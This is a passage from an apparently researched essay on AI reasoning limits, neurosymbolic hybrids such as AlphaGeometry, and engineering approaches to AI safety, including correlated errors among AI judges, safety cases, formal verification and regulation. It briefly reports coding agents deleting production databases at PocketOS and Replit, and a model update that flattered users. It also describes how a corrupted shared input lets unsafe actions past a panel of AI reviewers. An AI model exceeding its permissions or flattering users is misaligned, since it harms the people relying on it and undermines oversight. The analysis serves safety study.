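| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The evidence from new names and numbers is weak because, by the usual formula, a score of 87% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, about as large as the drops for the small models in the table. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the difference is not statistically significant under the assumptions of critics who prefer another test.

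*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a significant effect in only eight. The new questions also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the decline in several cases. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

The irrelevant remarks caused much larger drops. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. A model that understood counting should not make this mistake. Some of the other questions could mislead a person too, such as one about how much more the loaves in a purchase cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Mirzadeh and colleagues give no human scores for comparison.

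Their table also supports the view that scale and further training can give models abilities they lack. Adding two more conditions roughly halved the small models' scores but lowered GPT-4o's by only 7 points and o1-preview's by 2. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering, and the model also handled the irrelevant remarks best, though they still lowered its score by almost 19 points.

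A later model had a similar mixture of success and error on logic puzzles. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested GPT-5 on the 256 forms of the classic syllogism, such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". When the puzzles used ordinary words, the model judged 255 correctly but gave a wrong explanation for 16 of those, which a user who checked only the verdicts would not have noticed.

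### Moving disks

Apple researchers ran a more demanding test in 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes

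2ⁿ − 1 moves

or 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out the whole list without running any code, and a simulator checked each move. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each size.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their success then fell to nearly zero. As they approached this point, they began to reason at less length, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method made little difference. In River Crossing, where pairs of people must be ferried across a river with limits on who may be together, most models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

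Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, raised several objections:

- Some River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, and the automatic scoring counted the models' failure to find one as an error.
- Long move lists can exceed the amount of text a model may write. Some models stopped early and said that they wanted to avoid making the answer too long.
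- Models that had failed to list the moves could write a short program that solved the puzzle with 15 disks. Lawsen calls this test preliminary and did not run enough trials for firm statistics.

Lawsen was right about the unsolvable puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them from a revised version of their paper. The limit on output length explains less of the models' failure. At about ten tokens (chunks of text) per move, the models had room to solve the puzzle with 12 disks, but they began to fail at seven or eight. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around the fortieth of 255 moves, long before the models would have reached the limit.

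Compounding error is a better explanation for part of the collapse. A first mistake at around move 40 is about what to expect from a model that gets 97.5% of its moves right, and such a model would have less than a 1% chance of completing 255 moves without error. This would explain why supplying the method did not help, since a model can still make mistakes in carrying it out. It does not explain River Crossing, where models failed after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of that puzzle with more than two pairs, which would fit Marcus's view that networks do poorly outside their training data.

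*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built around a language model to guard against its slips. The system divided the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks into 1,048,575 steps. At each step, it asked the model for answers until one led the others by a set number of votes, and it discarded answers that showed signs of trouble. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

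The effect of voting is easy to calculate if there are only two possible answers and errors are independent. If each vote is right with probability p, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

With p at 99% and a lead of three votes, the chance of an error at each step is about one in a million, so the system has a 34% chance of completing all the steps without an error. A lead of four votes raises that chance to about 99%. Voting cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. It helps here only because someone has already divided the task into small steps with clear answers.

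Later studies have not settled whether newer models have overcome the collapse by themselves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and reports that performance still collapsed beyond a certain difficulty. On the 108 original tasks in *A2RBench* (2026), a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5 scored 38% and the later GPT-5.4 scored 23%. GPT-5 used more than three times as many tokens per task, so the newer model does not necessarily reason worse.

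### A network that proposes and an engine that proves

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, is one of the clearest examples of the hybrid design. It proves theorems in plane geometry, where the hardest part is often to add a point or line that the question does not mention. It works in a loop:

1. A person translates the problem into a formal language of points, lines and circles.
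2. A symbolic engine applies the rules of geometry to the given facts and lists everything that follows. If the statement to prove is on the list, the system has finished.
3. If it is not, a neural network suggests an extra point.
4. The engine adds the point and tries again.

Suppose the triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The network might suggest adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine then finds that the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, because AB equals AC, BD equals DC, and AD is a side of both. The triangles are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal. A useless suggestion from the network would have wasted time but could not have led to a false proof, because the engine deduces every step.

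DeepMind trained the network on 100 million synthetic examples, made with the same engine that checks the network's suggestions. DeepMind generated random diagrams, let the engine deduce what it could, and worked backwards to find which points a proof needed.

Researchers have since compared other systems with AlphaGeometry on the same 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues tried older algebraic methods in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024). *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) chose the extra points at random or by fixed guidelines. TongGeometry, the system in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), uses a network to judge which approaches are promising.

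| System | Source of the extra points | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic methods alone | no network | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | trained network | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | trained network | 27 |
| Random baseline | chance | 25 |
| HAGeo | fixed guidelines | 28 |
| TongGeometry | trained networks | 30 |

The systems use different engines, so the table does not show how much a network adds on its own. But adding random points worked as well as using AlphaGeometry's trained network, which suggests that the success came mostly from the symbolic engine. Learning seems to matter more for the hardest problems, since TongGeometry's network for judging possible approaches was instrumental in solving the last two.

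A hybrid is also limited by its formal language, because it cannot solve a problem that the language cannot express, however much its network is trained. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) describes DeepMind's improved version of AlphaGeometry, which solved 84% of the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original. Part of the gain came from extending the language, which increased the share of problems it could express from 66% to 88%.

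### Proofs in ordinary language

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, applies the same division of labour to other branches of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that uses a small, trusted program to check every step. The network proposes steps, Lean rejects invalid ones, and successful proofs become training data. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six olympiad problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the system needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

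A year later, language models did better without a proof checker. An advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the questions and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, within the time limits. This is strong evidence against the claim that a network needs a separate symbolic engine to do difficult mathematics. Symbolic programs may still have helped during training, because developers often reward reasoning models for answers that a program can verify.

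But human experts had to read those proofs to establish that they were right. A checker is valuable because it makes a system dependable even if its network is not. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being correct and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

or about 99% for 500 attempts. Without a checker, the user would have 500 plausible proofs, about five of them correct, and would have to find those five by reading. With a checker, the system can discard the false ones, and when it finds no proof it reports that instead of inventing one.

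By 2026 the two approaches had begun to merge. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro found an argument for problem 728 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned the argument into a formal proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. Language models produced both the argument and the formal proof, and Lean was the only component that had not been trained.

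In the same case, the original wording of the problem was faulty, so people had to work out what Erdős had meant to ask. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended question. Engines can also contain faults. An olympiad gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs by hand because AlphaGeometry had produced some erroneous ones, possibly through programming mistakes.

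### Whether a network that runs code is a hybrid

Marcus thinks these developments vindicate his view. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he took DeepMind's two systems as a sign of where the field was heading. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he extended the claim to ordinary chatbots, because they do better when they can run code. A code interpreter, the program that runs the code, manipulates symbols in just the sense he had described. Lawsen's test fits this view, since a model that cannot reliably list 255 moves can write a few lines of code that list 32,767.

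One obvious reply is that although developers supplied the interpreter, the models learned from data how to write programs and when to use them. An interpreter contains no knowledge of time, space or causality, so it is the kind of general-purpose tool that Sutton's argument allows. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) supports both sides. It reports that some networks trained to use an external memory could handle logical problems with 1,000 elements, far more than in their training data. They learned the procedure from examples, but needed a tool outside the network to apply it at that scale. The gain was more limited on the Tower of Hanoi.

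Some critics accuse Marcus of weakening his claim after the fact. That is only partly fair, because his 2020 paper already counted AlphaGo and Google Search as hybrids. But if any network connected to a conventional program counts as a hybrid, then most useful AI products are hybrids, and a prediction that hybrids will succeed can hardly fail. Chatbots that run code do not vindicate the more distinctive part of his proposal, which is to give AI systems explicit, partly built-in knowledge of the everyday world.

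Shojaee and colleagues barred tools from their test, which they compare to a mathematics exam taken without software. Excluding tools is reasonable for studying what a model can do by itself, but a user who only needs the right answer should judge the model together with its tools. Shojaee and colleagues also argue that using tools well requires the same careful reasoning. The deletion at PocketOS supports this argument, since the agent's command worked as written but was the wrong command to send.

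### Where a program can check the answer

Mathematics suits hybrids unusually well because a program can check whether a proof is valid. Software can only partly be checked this way. A compiler can reject code that breaks the rules of the language, and tests can run the code on chosen inputs, but the code may still fail on inputs that nobody thought to include. Programmers can also prove that code meets a formal specification, but few programs have a complete one, and writing it can take more work than writing the code.

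Elsewhere a checker can usually cover only part of a task. A program can verify that a cited court case exists, but not that it supports the argument. It can stop an agent from deleting a database, or a car from exceeding the speed limit. No program can certify that an unfamiliar object at the roadside will stay there, that a patient's early symptoms are sepsis, or that someone should apologise after a quarrel. In these cases the facts are uncertain, or people disagree about the right answer.

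Marcus and Davis proposed using common-sense knowledge to handle open-ended situations, where their proposal has the least evidence. Marcus objected that Sutton's examples came from closed-ended tasks, but many of the best hybrids also work on closed-ended tasks. AlphaGo, AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and the system that solved a Rubik's Cube, another of Marcus's examples, all work under fixed rules that someone could write down in full.

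## The proposal to engineer AI like other safety-critical technology

Even when no program can check an AI system's answers, engineers can limit how often the system fails and how much damage its failures do. Marcus and Davis told InfoQ that AI needs the attention to safety that stops toasters from catching fire. In their chapter on trust, they borrow methods from engineers of lifts, bicycles and spacecraft, and call for laws and industry standards to make these methods compulsory. Some of the methods transfer easily to neural networks, but others depend on the kind of knowledge engineers have about steel, which they lack for networks.

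### Advice from older trades

Engineers build in safety margins. The book extract in The Economist gives the example of a lift that should never carry more than half a ton but can carry five. Marcus and Davis argue that if a driverless car's pedestrian detector would be good enough at 99.9999% accuracy, its developers should aim for 99.99999%.

Engineers can calculate a cable's strength and choose a thicker one, but AI developers have no equally predictable way to cut a network's error rate tenfold, which weakens the comparison. Checking such an improvement is also hard. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, it takes about 3 million cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million, and 30 million to show that it is below one in ten million. Developers can more easily add a safety margin around a network than inside it,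 for instance by making a car drive more slowly or requiring a higher score before a system reports a face match.

Car makers also run stress tests, such as crash tests and trials in extreme climates. As a warning, the book cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose rubber seals had worked in warm weather but failed at a cold launch. Researchers have run similar tests on AI by turning objects over or giving agents faulty tools, but the systems they tested were often already in use.

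A fail-safe is a last resort for preventing disaster. A lift has brakes that grip the rails if the cable breaks, and this works because a stationary lift is safe. Stopping a car in a motorway lane may be dangerous, and a hospital that switches off its sepsis alarm loses the true alerts along with the false ones. Many organisations have not even planned how to switch an AI system off. SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026) reports a poll of 681 European professionals in security, audit and related work by ISACA, their trade association. Asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, 59% did not know, and only 21% said within half an hour, which is far longer than the nine seconds in which the agent at PocketOS did its damage.

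Marcus and Davis also recommend older, well-tested techniques where the stakes are high, and would not try out a graduate student's latest algorithm on the power grid. This is sensible, but age alone is a poor guide, and a long record is useful evidence only if it comes from a similar use. Epic's first sepsis model used logistic regression, a decades-old method, and the newer technique that replaced it did better.

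The proposal's last recommendation is to design systems that people can maintain. OpenAI could quickly withdraw an update that made its model flatter users because it still had the previous version. Retraining a network to remove one fault can disturb its other answers, so each repair needs a new round of tests.

### What a tolerance would require

Marcus and Davis complain that machine learning does not even have procedures for guaranteeing that a system works within a given tolerance. When manufacturers guarantee a tolerance, they state the quantity it applies to, the largest permitted deviation and the conditions under which the guarantee holds.

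The complaint was too sweeping even in 2019, because machine learning can supply the quantity and the deviation. Conformal prediction, which dates from the 1990s, does so for any model. Suppose engineers check the braking-distance program against 99 new stops and find that the tenth-largest error is 40 centimetres. The error on the next stop will then be 40 centimetres or less with a probability of at least 90%.

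But the proof assumes that the next stop comes from the same source as the 99, so it gives no assurance on ice or at motorway speed. An engine maker can state a temperature range, but nobody has a complete list of the conditions that affect a program's interpretation of a street scene. Marcus made the same point to The Economist about validation, in which developers test a system in a number of circumstances and hope the results hold in extraordinary ones.

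### When two detectors share a fault

Redundancy means having a second component that can do the job if the first one fails. Marcus and Davis's examples are a bicycle's two brakes and a driverless car that has lidar as well as cameras. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases.

Independence is a strong assumption. Let p be each detector's miss rate and β the share of its misses that come from a cause affecting both, such as fog. Then, for small p,

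joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 0.001 and β at 10%, the shared causes contribute one in 10,000, and the independent part adds less than one in a million.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two detectors, joint misses per million | Three detectors, joint misses per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |

Reliability engineers call the share of failures that have a common cause the beta factor, or β. Once a tenth of detectors' misses have a common cause, a third detector of the same kind is almost worthless. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes using the beta factor for AI systems that review one another's work.

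Software has long been a source of common-cause failures. Four of the space shuttle's five computers ran the same program, so one programming error could have stopped all four, and NASA gave the fifth a backup program written by a different contractor. Having different people write the programs reduces this risk less than one might expect. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people independently wrote a program to the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

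In Uber's test car, the same software interpreted the data from all the sensors, and Volvo's separate braking system, which might have acted as a backup, was off.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Many developers now use one language model to check another. The checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

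Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. Random choice is a weak baseline, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest and people would be drawn to it too. But whatever causes the shared errors, they mislead a user who takes a second model's agreement as confirmation.

Voting can therefore reduce accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

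Questions that every model fails are the most worrying for redundancy, because no combination of the models can get them right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models it tested missed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A calculation based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, however. The effect also disappeared on a set of multiple-choice science questions, so its size evidently depends on the subject.

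A standard formula converts the overlap into a number of independent votes. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product descriptions, had 21 judge set-ups with an average correlation of 0.36, worth about 2.6 votes. The panel still did better than any of its members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families amounted to about two votes, and the panel was no better than its best judge.

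Buying the second model from another company may not solve the problem. Correlations in *SynthAVE* were lower between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found no benefit from pairing models from different families. The gains it found came from pairing a model that was reluctant to commit with a decisive one. Anyone who wants an independent check therefore has to measure how much the models' errors overlap on the task itself, rather than assume that models from different companies err independently.

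AI reviewers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to their training, such as receiving the same corrupted input. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three AI reviewers that blocked an unsafe action unless two approved it. The vote let through 0.4% of unsafe actions under normal conditions and 99.6% when all three reviewers received the same corrupted observation. The simulation assumed that such a fault would mislead each reviewer most of the time, so it shows how a vote can fail but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

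### Making the case that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators require one for nuclear plants and extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The company has to explain why it believes the system is safe so that an assessor can challenge its reasoning.

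For a small driverless bus that carries students across a campus at up to 15 km/h, the main claim might be that it will not hit a pedestrian who steps into its path at least 10 metres away. At top speed, 4.2 metres per second, the bus travels 2.1 metres during a half-second delay and another 2.2 metres while braking, 4.3 metres in total. The argument is that a bus that detects people at 10 metres has more than twice the distance it needs to stop. Each part of the argument requires evidence.

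| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor might object |
|---|---|---|
| The bus detects people at 10 metres | 30,000 recorded encounters without a miss, which supports a rate below 1 in 10,000 | all the recordings come from daylight |
| It stops within 4.3 metres | brake tests with a full load, on dry and wet roads | nobody tested it on ice |
| If the detector fails, a separate laser scanner stops the bus | tests with the detector switched off | the scanner and the detector draw power from one battery |

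The company can answer the objections by collecting evidence at night, keeping the bus indoors in freezing weather, and fitting brakes that engage when the power fails. These objections would not have come up if the company had offered only a single accuracy figure. Waymo also combines several kinds of evidence to argue that its cars are safe.

The method has also failed in a well-known case. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger but was full of errors. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

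### Four standards for vehicles

The car industry has the most developed standards for systems of this kind. They are voluntary in most countries, although manufacturers often require suppliers to follow them and courts can consider them.

| Standard | Hazards it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) | electronics or software that malfunction | rate each hazard by severity, exposure and how well a driver could control it, then meet stricter requirements for worse hazards |
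| ISO 21448 (2022) | systems that work as designed but whose design or sensing is inadequate, and foreseeable misuse | search for unsafe situations, known and unknown, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| UL 4600 (2020) | fully autonomous vehicles as a whole | a safety case, independent assessment and monitoring in use |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | safety requirements for the AI, control over training data, testing and monitoring after release |

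ISO 26262 alone would not have helped much in understanding the crash in Tempe, because most of the software behaved as Uber had designed it. Engineers following ISO 21448 are supposed to look for insufficiencies such as software that assumes pedestrians use crosswalks or an operator who stops watching the road.

UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address, but sets no maximum crash rate. This makes it suitable for new designs but leaves much to the assessor's judgment. Companies can't use any of the standards to determine when they have found enough of the unknown situations. Waymo, for example, discovered its trouble with school buses after driving more than 100 million miles.

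### Proofs about networks

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a program behaves correctly for every input in a given range, including those that even extensive testing would leave unchecked.

A tiny network illustrates the method. It has two inputs, a and b, and one hidden unit, and it brakes if its output is above zero:

h = max(0, 2a − b)

output = 3 − 2h

If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b is between 0.5 and 1.1, h is in the same range, and the output is between 0.8 and 2.0. The network brakes for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

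In a large network, ranges calculated this way soon become too wide to prove anything, because the calculation ignores that many units respond to the same inputs. A more exact method considers separately the cases where each unit is on (passing its value along) and off (replacing it with zero). If 300 units could be either on or off, there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

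In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to avoid most of these combinations. They verified networks of 300 hidden units for a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In one proof, they showed that 42 of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within specified distances and speeds. Such a proof is possible because the networks have only five inputs, such as distance and speed, so engineers can define the dangerous situation exactly.

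Later tools can handle image networks with millions of weights, but they usually prove only that the answer stays the same when the pixels of a particular picture change very slightly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) extended this kind of guarantee to ImageNet by taking a network's most common answer across many noisy copies of each picture. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. For 49% of the test pictures, the answer was right and guaranteed to stay right under any change smaller than 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

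That limit is small. Changing each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture by 1/255, as in the earlier attack on a linear classifier, gives a total change of about 1.5, three times the limit.

A bigger obstacle is that nobody has a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like. A proof can establish that a network gives the same answer for all pictures close to one photograph, but whether that answer is right depends on the label a person gave the photograph. No comparable method can prove that a leading language model, with many billions of weights, gives only true or harmless answers.

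### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving that an AI system's effects are acceptable without fully understanding its network. The design has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system's actions meet the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for instance that the chance of harm stays below one in a million.

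For a coding agent, the world model could describe databases, backups and access tokens, and the specification could forbid any sequence of actions that leaves both the live data and the backups deleted. A verifier might well be able to prove that the agent meets this specification in a small company's system. But the world model would have to include the fact that a token created for managing web domains could also delete a storage volume. Crane did not know his token could do this, so if the model had been based on his understanding, the agent could have deleted the database despite a valid proof.

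Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that no model of bodies, cities or economies is accurate enough for a proof about the model to guarantee what happens in the world. He also doubts that AI will soon remove this obstacle, because the problem is often a lack of detailed data about the physical world rather than a lack of reasoning power.

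Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model. They argue that people can inspect and criticise an explicit model more easily than a network's weights, and that the system can switch to a safer mode when events differ from the model's predictions. Their approach is most convincing for narrow systems with well-understood surroundings, much as hybrids work best in mathematics. It has not yet produced a guarantee for a general-purpose assistant.

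### What the law required at the end of 2026

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires some of what the book advises. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assist the police, and requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article does not set an error rate. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and requires measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples where appropriate.

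These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that companies first needed the supporting technical standards, which were late.

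The United States has no general federal law of this kind. Illinois requires by law audits of companies that develop the most powerful models. President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

OpenAI has called for safety cases before large training runs. Developers would then have to argue for a model's safety before training it, which matters if a model can do damage during training or internal testing. Because the least evidence is available at that stage, the case would have to rest on the developer's safeguards and on forecasts from smaller models.

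### Reporting failures

Aviation became safer partly because investigators publish what went wrong and pilots report near misses. In the United States, companies are required to report crashes of automated vehicles, which has let outsiders examine Waymo's record. No comparable record exists for chatbots and agents, which is one reason nobody knows how often agents delete databases.

Governments are starting to require AI companies to report serious incidents. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report them within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026, and New York will set a 72-hour limit from January 2027. The American laws mainly address catastrophic risks and would probably not have covered the deletions at Replit and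 PocketOS. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* describes British proposals that come closer to covering such incidents. They could require the organisations they cover to monitor what their agents do, notify others affected by an incident and preserve evidence, but they still need consultation and approval by Parliament.

For now, much of the information about ordinary failures comes from surveys. BSI, Britain's national standards body, commissioned a poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine countries. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the previous year and that 38% had an AI governance programme. According to Mynavi News' *BSI、日本企業の74%が過去1年にAIの不具合を経験したとする調査レポートを公開* (2026), the poll took place in August, and failures included hallucinations, inappropriate chatbot replies and agents that did not act as intended.

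With a definition that broad, it is surprising that a quarter of the leaders reported no failure. The consequences are more informative than the failure rate. Among organisations with a failure, 44% reported wasted working time, 30% a security breach and 28% an effect on safety. Only 47% of all organisations had a process for managing AI incidents, so many of the failures probably weren't properly recorded. BSI sells training and certification in AI management, so it has an interest in the finding that companies need more of both.

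### Cost, moving targets and paperwork

Controls take money and time. David Menninger of the research firm ISG says in ITPro's *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* that governance can add months to a project when a company leaves it until the end. Enza Iannopollo of Forrester, another research firm, concludes that companies should introduce controls during pilots, when they are easier to test and adjust. This reduces the money and time required, but people still have to review outputs and keep records.

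The case against delay is stronger when the delayed product would save lives. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives over the following decades than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Waymo's injury record supports this argument. But a company would still need to know whether its cars are safer, which requires much of the testing and reporting that the engineering approach demands.

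Another objection is that safety standards are written for systems with a fixed function. An engineer who follows ISO 26262 begins by defining the system and listing its hazards, which is feasible for lane keeping. But the same chatbot may draft a court filing and discuss epilepsy medicine, and its developer may replace the model a few months later, so no list of its hazards will be complete.

One response is to assess each use of a model instead of the model in general. A hospital or law firm can define what it wants a system to do, test the current version for that use, and repeat the tests after an update. This approach doesn't cover members of the public who use a chatbot for many different purposes, and it requires expertise that many buyers lack.

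Audits can also certify that documents exist without establishing that the system is safe, as happened with the Nimrod. BSI's poll gives reason to suspect a similar problem in AI. Mynavi News reports that 65% of the leaders thought their organisation had properly implemented a standards-compliant policy on safe AI use, but only 38% had a governance programme. LBC reports a survey of 400 British and American security managers in which more than a third had written rules on what staff must not enter into AI tools but no technical means of enforcing them. BlackFog, the security company that commissioned the survey, has an interest in such results.

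An audit is more valuable when the auditor runs the system, as the National Physical Laboratory did with the British police's face-search program. Even then, someone has to act on the result. The police made a change in response, but soon reversed it.
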